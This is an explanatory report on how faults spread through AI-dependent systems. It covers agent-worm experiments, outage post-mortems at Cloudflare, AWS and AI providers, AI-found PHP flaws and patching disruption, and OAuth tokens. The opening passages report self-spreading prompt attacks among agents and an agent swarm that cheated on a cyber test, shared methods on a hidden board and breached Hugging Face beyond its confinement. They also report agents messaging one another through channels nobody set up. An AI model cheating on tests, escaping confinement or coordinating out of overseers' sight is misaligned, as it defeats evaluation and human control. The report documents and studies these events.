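The researchers largely decided how many agents each one met, what the agents had permission to do and whether a human was watching. Those choices determine all three parts of the reproduction number. For example, Zhang and colleagues projected how AgentWorm would spread among 40,000 agents if each contacted five others per round. Even if owners cleaned up half of the infected agents every round, between 37% and 58% would remain infected, depending on the model. Zhang and colleagues measured the success rates used in this projection but assumed the five contacts, and they used a more complicated formula than the product above.

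Real channels are also noisier than test beds. Zhang and colleagues expect other messages to distract agents from the worm, and people in the chat to notice odd requests. Papadopoulos and colleagues saw this kind of distraction when they built a copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Ideas that spread well in private conversations failed there, partly because unrelated posts diluted them and partly because agents trusted strangers' posts less. The only idea that spread moderately well relied in part on conventional malicious software.

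Some design choices make the experiments milder than real attacks can be. AgentWorm, for instance, used fixed templates, whereas a real attacker could keep changing the wording until it worked. Its 63% rate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit for agents in general.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also looked for self-spreading ideas on the real Moltbook, in posts up to 18 March 2026. They found about 2,000 posts by some 400 authors that tried to start one, but no clear case of an idea spreading beyond the first agents to repeat it. In the most prominent campaign, seven accounts posting in near-perfect rhythm produced most of the traffic. A few other agents did as these accounts asked, but stopped when the seven stopped. One mock religion lasted a little longer after its main promoter began posting less, though human owners may have helped sustain it.

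The closest thing to spread outside a laboratory occurred among the agents behind the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, which were supposed to be confined to a laboratory. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) traces the breach to a swarm cheating on a cyber test. The agents shared methods on a hidden message board, and some justified continuing by pointing out that others were doing the same. This resembles the copied cheating in Vaid's work, but Anderson cautions that an agent would probably have found the board only if it was already looking for ways to cheat. The example of others may therefore have encouraged these agents without being what led them to cheat in the first place.

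Anderson also describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which copies of Mythos 5 coordinated through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, reports that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's made 18,000 posts on a German message board, which they were using to communicate during a web search task. Neither case involved a known infection, but in both, agents in separate runs found ways to reach one another that nobody had set up for them. A company that counts only the channels it built may therefore underestimate c.

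## Outages at traffic filters, cloud platforms and AI providers

Outages show how faults have spread through services that people rely on, not just through networks that researchers built for experiments. The company responsible often publishes a post-mortem, a report on what went wrong. One of the most detailed post-mortems concerns a filter that uses an AI model to detect bots.

### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

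Cloudflare's bot filter uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. According to Cloudflare's post-mortem (2025), the model relies on a file of features, which are traits of a request that help tell people from bots. A database query rebuilt this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each new version to its whole network at once because bot operators change tactics quickly.

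At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on that database, which stores its data in pieces on many machines. Users normally see one combined table, but the change also let them see the descriptions of the underlying tables. The query used to generate the feature file looked up a table's columns by the table's name without specifying the database, so it now returned duplicate rows.

The software that reads the file reserves memory in advance to save time, and it accepts at most 200 features. The model normally uses about 60. The file with the duplicates exceeded 200, the program had no way to handle the resulting error, and it crashed. (Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, but 60 features would have to more than triple to pass 200. It does not explain the difference.)

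The first errors reached customers at 11:28, and an automated test caught them three minutes later. Finding the cause took much longer, partly because the network could recover or fail again every five minutes, which is very unusual for an internal error. Engineers were rolling out the permission change gradually, so the file came out right or wrong depending on which part of the database ran the query. Cloudflare had recently seen a series of attacks that flood a target with traffic, and it suspected another. Its status page, which runs entirely outside Cloudflare's network, then went down too. This was a coincidence, but it led some engineers to think an attacker was targeting both.

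The team spent the first hour and a half on a storage service called Workers KV, where the trouble had first appeared. By 13:37 it was confident that the feature file had caused the outage. It stopped new versions of the file from going out at 14:24, and by 14:30 a working file was in place worldwide and most traffic was flowing again. The last services recovered at 17:06, ending Cloudflare's worst outage since 2019.

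Outside measurements support this account. ThousandEyes, a monitoring firm owned by Cisco, found that visitors could still reach the servers but received errors. Its *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) reports that the errors occurred when the bot filter tried to assess a request.

The faults were in the query that built the AI model's file and in the software that loaded it, not in the model itself. The AI system was still part of the failure, though not its cause, because the model's need for fresh data was the reason a new file went to every machine every few minutes. Cloudflare evidently checked these files less strictly than input from its customers, since it promised afterwards to treat the two alike.

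### Blocked visitors and failed logins

Cloudflare was moving its customers to a new version of its proxy, the software that receives each request and passes it on. Both versions were in use that day, and they failed differently.

Engineers say a check fails closed if it blocks traffic when it breaks, and fails open if it lets traffic through. The new proxy failed closed, returning an error page for any traffic that depended on the bot filter. The old proxy kept running but gave every request a score of zero, as if it came from a bot. This affected only websites that used the score to block bots, which would have turned away large numbers of human visitors.

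The false scores may have been harder to spot than the error pages. An error page with Cloudflare's name on it shows that something has broken and who is responsible. A shop on the old proxy would have seen what looked like a surge in bot traffic and a filter working correctly.

A check can also fail stale, meaning it keeps using the last version that worked. Cloudflare's engineers ended the outage in a similar way, by manually restoring an earlier file. If the software had done this automatically, the filter might have missed some new bots for a few hours, but most websites would have stayed up.

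Logins failed because several of Cloudflare's products depend on one another. Companies use one of them, Access, to check who may open their internal applications. Access relied on Workers KV, which relied on the failing proxy. Most people who tried to log in through Access before 13:05 got an error page, but anyone already logged in could carry on. Access refused logins it could not verify, so the outage did not let unauthorised people in.

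Cloudflare's customers had a similar problem with the dashboard where they manage their settings. Its login page uses Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for whether a visitor is human, and Turnstile failed to load. Many customers therefore couldn't use the dashboard to change their settings when they most wanted to.

The outage included two small cascades. After the repair, the dashboard failed again from 14:40 to 15:30 because a backlog of login attempts and automatic retries overloaded it, until engineers added capacity. Cloudflare's debugging tools also used so much computing power recording the errors that they slowed the traffic still getting through.

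Some customers could route their traffic around Cloudflare, but they then lost its security filters, so an outage that no attacker caused could still expose them to attack. Krebs on Security (2025) lists questions for companies to ask afterwards, such as who approved the emergency changes and whether anybody has a plan to undo them.

ThousandEyes' *Internet Report Cloudflare Outage November 18 2025* (2025) also lists the AI providers OpenAI and Anthropic among the services the outage affected. Customers who used one as a backup for the other were still exposed, because both competitors relied on Cloudflare and a fault in its bot filter disrupted both.

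### The same kind of outage without AI

A faulty CrowdStrike update caused a similar outage in July 2024. CrowdStrike's security software also receives frequent small files that describe new threats, and the update was one of these files. The new threat description used 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing input, Windows crashed. Recovery was harder than at Cloudflare, which could replace its file centrally, because many of the crashed computers failed again each time they started and somebody had to repair them by hand.

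Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, had an outage in October 2025. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* traces it to a race condition, an error in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. Automated programs maintained the internet address record of a database that many other AWS services use. One program was running late and replaced newer addresses with an old set. Another then deleted the old set as out of date, which left the record empty, so services that needed the database could no longer find it.

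The features that made these outages large do not require AI. Cloudflare and CrowdStrike could each change software on huge numbers of machines within minutes, and a great many services at AWS depended on a single record. The Cloudflare outage of December 2025 also began with a rapid change. A bot filter that used only fixed rules would still need quick updates and could still crash on a bad one.

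AI may still make such outages more common by adding systems whose data must be updated everywhere at once. The Cloudflare outage shows how such a system can cause an outage, but not that the damage spread further than it would have with a different kind of filter.

### Ordinary faults at AI providers

AI providers also have outages for reasons that have little to do with their models. OpenAI publishes short post-mortems of some of its incidents, and several describe faults in routing, configuration or networks.

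OpenAI (2026) reports that a configuration change on 14 July 2026 sent too much of ChatGPT's web traffic to a small part of the available computers. Those computers overloaded, and some users could not load ChatGPT or sign in for about 40 minutes, until engineers reversed the change. ChatGPT as a whole had not run out of capacity, which shows that a service can overload without losing any machines.

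In another incident, a shared system inside OpenAI came under strain, and OpenAI describes different symptoms in three products. These would have looked unrelated to a customer. Requests from outside developers were delayed before they reached a model, and some failed. The coding agent Codex relied on a service that limits how many requests each user may send. When that service faltered, Codex wrongly displayed a message that users had exceeded their limit. ChatGPT users had trouble logging in.

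The longest of these disruptions began on 23 July 2026, when a supplier's network maintenance went wrong and interrupted traffic in one region. Service had started to recover by 11:16 Pacific time, but the supplier's automatic protection against traffic floods then caused a second wave of disruption, which lasted until about 14:26, according to OpenAI (2026). Like a bot filter, such a system decides which traffic to let through. This was a failure of automation, but it isn't proven that AI played a part, because the system may use only fixed rules.

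These incidents matter even though the models worked. An application that depends on ChatGPT also depends on OpenAI's routing and login system, and on the maintenance schedules of OpenAI's suppliers. Even an application without a chatbot may stop working if it calls a model in the background.

### The overlapping outages of 3 September 2026

On 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all failed within 90 minutes of one another. The times below come from the companies' status pages and statements, as reported by Xinhua, CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* and Cornelißen's *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok* (2026). The last two entries also draw on Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) and Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026).

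| Time (UTC) | Claude | Grok | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13:23 | Errors begin | | |
| 13:30 | | Outage begins | |
| 13:41 | Anthropic identifies the cause | | |
| 14:43 | | | Routing error begins |
| 15:17 | | | OpenAI applies a fix |
| 15:25 | Partial recovery | | |
| 16:16 | Disruption ends | | |
| 16:55 | | | OpenAI marks the incident resolved |
| About 17:00 | | Service restored | |

The times are approximate, and the reports differ by a few minutes. All three services had problems at the same time from 14:43 until at least 15:17. The overlap probably lasted longer, because OpenAI recorded more errors after its first fix. Claude and ChatGPT had "elevated errors", which means some requests still succeeded.

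A company that used Claude and kept ChatGPT as its standby would have had a working backup for the first 80 minutes, until ChatGPT became unreliable too. Recovery also looked slower to some customers than to the providers. According to its own log, Duke OIT's *AI* (2026), Duke University's IT office did not declare the OpenAI problem resolved until 18:33, more than an hour and a half after OpenAI did, though the office may have waited to be sure.

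Each company gave a brief explanation. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok and which many people still call xAI, blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. OpenAI cited the routing error. Anthropic reported only an infrastructure issue. None of the three had announced a common cause by the following day. OpenAI has since published a write-up of its incident, which may give more detail than the statements from that week.

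#### A shared supplier

An outage in Memphis could have affected both Claude and Grok, because Anthropic rents computers there from SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. SpaceXAI's parent company, SpaceX, says in a stock-market filing that Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity at two sites, Colossus and Colossus II (quoted in Willison, 2026). SpaceXAI's apology shows that the outage affected at least one outside customer.

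But Anthropic has not said that it was one of those customers. WIRED reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI cited an outside source for its problems. Claude and Grok may also run in different buildings. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) says that SpaceX rented out the first Colossus site after having trouble connecting the site to its other data centres. If so, a fault inside one building might have affected only one of the products, while a fault in a shared power supply or network could have affected both.

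The order of recovery also doesn't show whether Claude's problem was in Memphis. Claude was working again about 45 minutes before Grok, which could be because Anthropic had moved its work from Memphis to computers elsewhere or because its problem had never been in Memphis.

There is less reason to think that ChatGPT shared a supplier's fault with the other two. Its problems started more than an hour later, and OpenAI gave a different explanation. Early reports pointed to Cloudflare and Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, but ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* found that Azure, AWS and Google Cloud had reported no downtime that day. Cloudflare also told ITPro that its services were operating normally. This makes a shared cloud fault less likely but does not rule it out, because small faults do not always appear on status pages.

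#### Users moving from one service to the next

ChatGPT could instead have failed because people who could no longer use Claude or Grok switched to it, which fits the order of events. People do switch services during outages, and IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI ChatGPT Down?* describes increased activity at Claude, Gemini and Copilot during an earlier ChatGPT outage. Applications that switch automatically would have moved even faster than people.

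That speed is also a problem for this explanation. If the extra demand arrived within seconds or minutes, ChatGPT might have been expected to fail well before 14:43. But it was 7:43 in the morning in California, and demand may have kept rising as more Americans started work. A routing error can also occur without extra demand, as the July incident showed. However, engineers sometimes change the routing because demand is high. If they did so here, both explanations would be partly right.

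Info-Tech Research Group's *Overlapping AI outages expose an enterprise resilience gap* cites a report that complaints about Gemini rose sharply between about 14:45 and 15:15, just after ChatGPT ran into trouble. ChatGPT's users may have switched to Gemini and strained it, but the evidence is weak. Google reported no incident, and some people complain about the wrong service during a widely reported outage.

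Migration explains Claude and Grok poorly. They failed within minutes of each other, and extra users do not normally shut down a computing centre.

#### Coincidence

AI services have so many incidents that some will overlap by chance. The *AI Systems Status Report January 2026* (2026) from IsDown, a status-tracking company, lists 24 incidents totaling 88.8 hours at Anthropic and 14 totaling 44.8 hours at OpenAI. IsDown's *AI Systems Status Report February 2026* (2026) lists 55 incidents totaling 282.2 hours at Anthropic and 23 totaling 80.2 hours at OpenAI. If the two companies' incidents were unrelated and equally likely at any hour, the expected overlap would be about 5 hours in January and 34 hours in February.

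Grok's outage was the unusual one, since IsDown counted no incidents at xAI in either month. Suppose, then, that Grok is down for three and a half hours. If a provider has λ incidents an hour and they last d hours on average, the probability that at least one overlaps with Grok's outage is roughly:

1 − e^(−λ(3.5 + d))

At January's rates, the probability of an incident during the outage is 21% for Anthropic and 12% for OpenAI. The probability that both have one is about 2.5% at January's rates and about 11% at February's, so an overlap of all three would be uncommon but not very surprising.

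The start times are harder to attribute to chance. Claude's errors began about seven minutes before Grok's outage. The probability that an unrelated Anthropic incident would begin within seven minutes of Grok's outage, before or after, is about 0.8% at January's incident rate and 1.9% at February's.

All these figures are rough. The rates are from early 2026 and include many minor incidents, whereas the 3 September incident affected several of Anthropic's best models. Counting only major incidents would lower the estimated chance of coincidence. Incidents also tend to cluster in working hours, when engineers make changes and demand is high, which would raise the chance. People also examined that morning because the services failed together, and nobody calculates the odds for the many days when they did not.

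#### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The three outages may not share a single cause. The rental contract and the start times make it reasonable to suspect that a shared fault in Memphis affected Claude and Grok, but neither company has confirmed this. An unrelated routing error is the simplest explanation for ChatGPT's outage, which extra users may have made worse.

Anthropic could largely settle whether the two outages shared a cause by saying where the failed requests were running. If the errors were concentrated on computers in Memphis, the outages probably shared a cause. If requests handled elsewhere failed just as often from the first minute, they probably did not, unless losing Memphis had immediately overloaded the other sites. SpaceXAI could help by naming the partners it apologised to.

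For ChatGPT, the most useful evidence would be the number of requests OpenAI received between 13:23 and 14:43, compared with a normal Thursday. A steep rise before the first errors would support the migration explanation, particularly if many of the requests came from applications that usually use Claude. Complaint counts are not a substitute, because complaints rise after any failure, whatever its cause. OpenAI's record of the routing change would also help. Coincidence would look more likely if engineers had scheduled the change days earlier than if they had made it that morning to cope with extra traffic.

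### What post-mortems leave out

A good post-mortem can establish how a failure happened when outside measurements cannot. ThousandEyes could tell that Cloudflare's bot filter was involved, but only Cloudflare could find the query that returned duplicate rows. Even a good post-mortem may not identify the first cause, however. AWS took three days to publish its report on the October outage, and The Pragmatic Engineer points out that the company never explained why the late program had slowed down.

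Post-mortems are a poor guide to how often failures happen, because companies choose which incidents to write up. The totals on status pages cover more incidents but depend heavily on the method of counting. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* converts the companies' own uptime figures for 90 days into about 8 hours of downtime for ChatGPT and 13 for Claude's website. IsDown's total for Anthropic in February alone was more than 20 times the figure for Claude's website. The two sources cover different periods, and IsDown includes incidents in any Anthropic product, even if only a few requests failed. Neither is wrong, but they could lead to very different estimates of how often AI providers fail.

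The count of zero for xAI is also hard to interpret, because Grok may have been very reliable in those two months or xAI may have reported less. IsDown warns against comparing the providers directly because they differ so much in size.

Published accounts of outages almost entirely leave out failures that somebody prevented. Cloudflare sends out a feature file every five minutes, or about 105,000 a year, and its post-mortem of the November outage covers a few hours' worth. It gives no count of earlier files that came close to the limit, or of bad changes that tests caught before release. Those counts would help to show whether the outage was a freak accident or a likely result of the design.

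Outsiders sometimes learn of a partial success only because it appears in a report on a failure. In one incident, a software update at OpenAI removed a setting that ChatGPT needed to route requests. At the worst point, about 35% fewer conversation requests than usual succeeded, and automatic retries added to the traffic. But OpenAI notes that services outside the affected groups of machines kept working normally. Dividing the machines into groups had limited how far the failure spread.

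## AI-discovered software flaws and the disruption caused by repairing them

Many of the outages described so far began when engineers changed a working system. Repairing a security flaw also requires changing a working system, and operators have to make more of these repairs, often in a hurry, now that AI models are finding flaws in widely shared software. The AI in these cases is usually not an intermediary, but it can affect thousands of services that have never used it, because someone has used it to examine code they all run.

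The disruption begins when an AI model finds a flaw in software that many organisations share. The developers release a patch, but attackers can locate the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) cites a Google report that attackers now use language models to do this. Operators then rush to install the patch, or switch off the service until they can. Some systems fail to restart afterwards because the patch contains a mistake or conflicts with something else on the machine.

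Installing a patch without testing it can still be the right choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an untested patch has a 2% chance of closing an online shop for a day at a cost of $10,000, so the expected cost is $200. Testing for a week would remove most of that risk but leave the shop unpatched, with a 1% chance of a break-in costing $500,000, an expected cost of $5,000. If there is no patch yet, the owner can close the shop, but at $10,000 a day this is worthwhile only if the chance of a break-in that day is above 2%. Each owner may decide sensibly, but owners who run the same software all risk a bad patch, or close, on the same day.

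### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a free programming language that runs on a website's server and assembles the pages visitors see. WordPress, Drupal and the software behind Wikipedia all use it. PHP runs about 70% of websites by the usual estimate, but *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) gives this as a share of only those sites whose server-side language is known. *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability* (Forlini, 2026) cites a count by the security company Palo Alto Networks of 22.6 million potentially vulnerable installations.

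Two flaws became known in October 2026, both in the parts of PHP that manage memory and handle errors. Nearly every request to a PHP site uses these parts. In one flaw, a request that ran out of its allotted memory at certain points could make PHP leave data half-written and later read it as complete. In the other, a fatal error could leave PHP pointing at memory that belonged to an earlier request. Under the right conditions, an attacker could use either flaw to run code on the server without logging in.

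A developer noticed the problem before AI did. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that the developer saw the first signs of the memory flaw in 2024, while fixing something that an outside audit had found. PHP's security team worked out several possible repairs, but each had a drawback, such as breaking existing websites or forcing changes on many third-party extensions. Nobody knew of a way to exploit the flaw, and the team made decisions by consensus, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation calls the delay a "structural failure".

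AI models then helped to produce a working attack, which had been missing until then. The security firm Calif began auditing PHP with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 30 July 2026, and reported on 11 August that an attacker could run code on a server without any special conditions. OpenAI reported the same underlying flaw that day. On 24 August, the security firm Wiz reported further routes of attack. Krebs (2026), in *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today*, quotes Wiz's view that the attack required a chain of steps at the limit of what human researchers could manage, and that AI made it much easier.

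Three teams reported the problem within two weeks, which suggests that attackers with similar models could have found it too. But the teams were not fully independent, because Calif was working in an OpenAI programme. OpenAI said that, as far as it knew, AI had found the flaws before attackers did.

#### Keeping the secret

The flaws stayed private for two months while PHP's maintainers prepared the repair. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes how the company led a coalition in which Wiz, Cloudflare and others prepared protections in advance. OpenAI later drew on this experience to propose a five-stage process for handling such flaws. Zorz (2026) explains in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* that the process gives some organisations a head start, so that a hosting company, for example, can test a temporary fix before attackers hear of the flaw.

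Giving more organisations a head start helps more websites but makes a leak more likely. If each organisation independently has a 1% chance of leaking the secret, the chance of a leak is about 10% with ten organisations and 63% with a hundred. OpenAI has asked maintainers and operators how to balance the benefit to websites against the risk of a leak.

PHP kept the flaws secret until around 15:00 UTC on 20 October, two days before the planned release of the updates, when the flaws' catalogue numbers began circulating online. PHP then brought the release forward by a day. According to PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026), the developer Daniel Scherzer submitted the changes at 6:30 in the morning after four hours of sleep. The updates came out at 13:40 UTC on 21 October, according to a joint statement by the EU's cybersecurity agency cited in EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes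 Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026).

By then Cloudflare had been blocking attacks for more than ten hours. At 03:02 UTC it had switched on new rules in its web application firewall, a filter that stops suspicious requests before they reach a website. According to Cloudflare (2026), the rules also check a site's responses to keep exposed data from reaching an attacker. Concentration helped here because one company could protect many websites before any of their owners had a patch. The rules did not protect sites outside Cloudflare's network, and its customers still needed the patch.

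#### Closing websites as a precaution

EU cybersecurity officials told operators who could not patch to shut down, according to KSL's *Cyber agency warns websites may go dark as PHP prepares critical fix*. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Critical flaws in ubiquitous website software draw urgent warning from NSA, FBI*, reports similar advice from US agencies. Some Dutch and Finnish government agencies took their websites offline. The closures disrupted government services in the UK, Finland and Japan, according to ABC News' *What to know about the AI-detected security hole* (2026).

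Some sites stayed down after the release because their operators were waiting for a patch that suited their software, or were testing one. Sites running old versions of PHP were harder to repair. Wiz found that every version from the past decade had at least one of the flaws, but the PHP project issued patches only for versions 8.2 to 8.5. Sites on older versions needed either a fix from another supplier or a full upgrade, and a full upgrade is more likely to break something than a small patch.

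According to Scribner, "dozens" of sites closed briefly. Even if journalists missed most of the closures, the total would be tiny compared with 22.6 million installations. But AI helped cause this disruption, and no attacker had to act for it to happen.

#### How many attacks succeeded

The first reports on attacks disagreed. Krebs wrote on 21 October that experts said attackers were already exploiting the flaws, and Cloudflare had detected attempts. gHale's *Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now* (2026) reports that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, said on the same day that it had seen no exploitation. The sources may have meant different things by "exploitation". Cloudflare had seen traffic aimed at the flaws, which does not prove that anybody got in. EconoTimes' *Cloudflare Enabled PHP Firewall Protections Before Oct. 21 Fixes* (2026) reports that PHP's security team knew of no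 working attack outside testing when it released the updates.

On 26 October CISA added both flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities and gave civilian federal agencies until 29 October to patch them. But Greig (2026) points out in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* that CISA also counts failed attempts as exploitation. Two security companies, Sophos and Palo Alto Networks, had meanwhile announced successful attacks and then retracted the claims. On 27 October, Jones (2026), in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws*, reported confirmation of successful attacks, which had been slow to follow the earlier warnings.

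Some attacks therefore probably succeeded, but later than the first warnings implied. The closures may still have been necessary. Attackers had fewer vulnerable sites to try in the first days, partly because operators had patched, protected or switched off their sites.

### More repairs, and repairs that fail

Another PHP flaw became public two days after the October updates. *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reported on 19 November that PHP was about to fix it. By then, operators had gone nearly four weeks without an official patch. The new release repaired seven critical flaws, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026), and one of the repairs completed an October fix that had not fully worked.

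Java, a programming language that many large companies depend on, needed an urgent repair in the same week. Calif had used AI to help find the flaw. Oracle, which owns Java, released an update, and on 17 November CISA urged organisations to install it. Cloudflare added six emergency firewall rules the next day, but Releasebot's *Application Security Updates & Release Notes* (2026) shows that by default the rules recorded suspicious requests without blocking them. Cloudflare was worried about false positives, meaning legitimate requests that look like attacks. The rules therefore gave customers no protection unless they switched on blocking, which risked turning away real users.

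On 20 November, Cloudflare (2026) announced rules to block attacks on a flaw in popular web software written in Ruby, another programming language. This time the rules covered all its customers, including those on free plans. Within a month, operators had needed emergency protection for software in three major programming languages.

Finding software flaws has become cheap. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a single automated run that confirmed 948 flaws in Linux, the operating system that most web servers use, and generated a patch for each. The flaws let someone with limited access to a computer gain more control over it. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw.

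People still have to check the reports and the repairs. PHP's security team disclosed 15 flaws between 1 July and 21 October, and worked through more than 100 other reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI helps the team sort reports, but a person makes every decision. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes the team as a small group of volunteers and contractors with limited time. A model can generate a patch in minutes, but the hard part of the PHP repair was choosing one that would not break other people's software.

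More repairs also mean more outages, even if each repair is fairly safe. Suppose a company installs 20 urgent patches a year and 0.5% of them cause an outage. It can expect one such outage every ten years. If the number of patches rises to 200 and haste doubles the failure rate to 1%, it can expect two a year.

#### Cloudflare's outage of December 2025

A firewall rule can be quicker to deploy than a patch, but it can also go wrong. When the flaw in React became public in December 2025, Cloudflare wanted its firewall to read more of each request so that it could recognise attacks on the flaw. According to the company's post-mortem, engineers were introducing this change gradually when they noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger amount of data. They did not need the tool at the time, so they switched it off using a system that updates the whole network within seconds.

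Disabling the tool exposed a bug in Cloudflare's older proxy that had gone unnoticed for years. The proxy looked for a result that the tool would have produced, did not find it, and returned error pages to visitors. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected only customers who were on the older proxy and used Cloudflare's standard set of firewall rules.

The change that reached every machine at once caused the damage, while the gradual one did no harm. This is the usual argument for releasing updates in stages. AI had no proven part in this outage, so the last step of the chain can evidently happen without it.

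### The outages of November 2026

Three weeks after the PHP release, several large organisations had outages within about a week, and many people blamed AI. The causes in the table come from statements by the organisations and officials, as reported by Grantham-Philips and colleagues and by Walker (2026) in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*.

| Service | Date | Stated cause | Evidence of an AI role |
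|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | 11 or 13 November | A hidden defect in a network fix that Microsoft began installing in the summer, combined with more traffic and less server capacity | Microsoft ruled out AI and agents |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | 13 November | A flood of network traffic that destabilised old equipment | None reported |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | A software bug that affected internal hardware systems | None reported |
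| Apple | 17 November | An internal update | None reported |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | 17 November | "Scheduled routine maintenance", according to the NSA; patching after the PHP alert, according to the Director of National Intelligence | Indirect and disputed: AI helped find the PHP flaws |

The date of the Microsoft outage is uncertain because Grantham-Philips and colleagues give 11 November, but the live coverage they link to is dated 13 November.

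The FAA's failure had the most visible effect. It led to the longest nationwide halt to departing flights in 25 years, lasting more than four hours. The Microsoft outage resembled the cascades described earlier, since traffic overwhelmed the servers as they tried to recover. The US government said there was no sign that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them. (Somebody did breach an unclassified CIA system that month, but that was a separate incident.)

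Microsoft has denied that AI was a direct cause, but it has not said what its network fix was meant to repair, so it is unclear whether AI played a part earlier in the chain of events. Microsoft began installing the fix in the summer, so it cannot have been a response to October's public PHP alert. It could have addressed some other flaw or an ordinary network problem.

The NSA outage is the only one of the five that an official has tied to a flaw found with AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told Fox News that patching after the PHP alert had caused some systems to "not come back up", and that this had happened at the NSA. The agency mentioned only maintenance. Both accounts could be true, because installing patches is a normal part of maintenance, but neither makes clear whether the NSA rushed to install the patch or scheduled it for a quiet period. If Clayton is right,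 AI contributed to the outage indirectly, by helping to find the flaw that was being patched.

### Added disruption or coincidence

Downdetector, a website where people report problems with online services, received nearly 6 million reports from the US in the seven days to 16 November, which Walker reports was the highest weekly total in a year. Yet its data showed only three major outages in the preceding 30 days, compared with a typical five.

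Neither figure is very surprising. Every year has a worst week, so the record means little without knowing how much worse it was than the second-worst. If five outages are typical for a 30-day period and they happen independently, a period will have three or fewer about 27% of the time. Even if all three fell in the same week, chance alone would produce a week with at least three about once every nine weeks.

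Both counts could be right if there were fewer outages than usual but each affected more people, which would be a sign of fragility. But publicity also produces complaints. Koebler (2026), in *Everything*, notes that once a string of outages is in the news, people notice incidents they would otherwise have ignored, such as a cyberattack on the International Ice Hockey Federation.

The November outages may show that patching flaws found by AI is adding disruption. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is AI Breaking the Internet?* (2026) identifies this patching as the apparent cause. Walker also reports that experts see a rush to update software, which can lead to more downtime. AI may also contribute by helping engineers write code faster than reviewers can check it. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested that AI systems that write and change code could have caused some of the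 outages. David Woods, who studies how complex systems fail, told Walker that organisations are removing tests and safeguards to run faster and more cheaply.

Alternatively, people may be seeing a pattern in unrelated events. The security expert Bruce Schneier told Walker that people tend to interpret coincidences as conspiracies. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, said that the incidents had very little in common, and that cascading failures have happened for decades and have nothing to do with AI-written code. Koebler argues that the failures are not directly connected but share broader causes in neglected infrastructure.

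The stated causes suggest that most of the November outages were coincidental. Only the NSA case has a reported link to an AI-found flaw, and the Council on Foreign Relations' explanation goes beyond what the companies' statements support. A faulty update may not be a security repair, or may repair a flaw that was found without AI. The companies could clarify this by saying what each failed change was for, when they had originally planned to make it, and whether they shortened the usual tests.

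The evidence that repairs added disruption is stronger for October. The PHP closures directly followed the discovery of the flaws, operators explained why they were closing, and officials had told them to close. AI-driven repair has therefore caused some disruption, though most of it so far has been brief and limited.

That disruption has to be weighed against the attacks the repairs may have prevented. The Council on Foreign Relations, citing an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that by some measures ransomware and other destructive attacks have fallen in recent months, even as AI has exposed more flaws. If early discovery is stopping attacks, a few hours of closed websites may be worthwhile.

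Police action or a change in criminals' tactics could also explain the decline in ransomware, so it does not prove that the repairs are working. Ransomware is also only one kind of harm. The Council mentions North Korean hackers' theft of more than $6 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance in October and breaches of several US government agencies, and it warns that AI might break the cryptography that online trust depends on. Large companies can usually patch quickly, but many smaller organisations cannot. Wiz expected attackers to use the PHP flaws to install hidden control panels on websites, and these break-ins may not appear in counts of destructive attacks until the attackers use the panels.

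## Breaches of the credentials and cryptography that establish identity

A fully patched service will still admit an intruder with a valid key. Online services use these keys to identify one another, and AI assistants accumulate them because an assistant needs one for every account it works in.

### How one service trusts another

Suppose a dentist wants an AI assistant to manage the appointments in her Google calendar. OAuth, the usual standard for this, lets her grant access without giving the assistant her password. The assistant's website sends her to Google, where she logs in with her password and a code from her phone. Google then lists the permissions, or scopes, that the assistant is requesting. Reading her calendar is one scope, and sending email in her name is another. If she agrees, Google gives the assistant an access token limited to those scopes.

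The assistant attaches the token to each request. Google checks that the token is genuine and unexpired and that its scope covers the request. It does not ask for the password or phone code again, so a thief who has the token can make requests without them.

Access tokens typically expire within hours. Google also issues a refresh token, which the assistant exchanges for new access tokens as the old ones expire, so the dentist doesn't have to log in several times a day. A refresh token can last for months, or until somebody revokes it by telling Google to stop accepting it. A thief who can use the refresh token as well as the access token could therefore keep access for months instead of hours.

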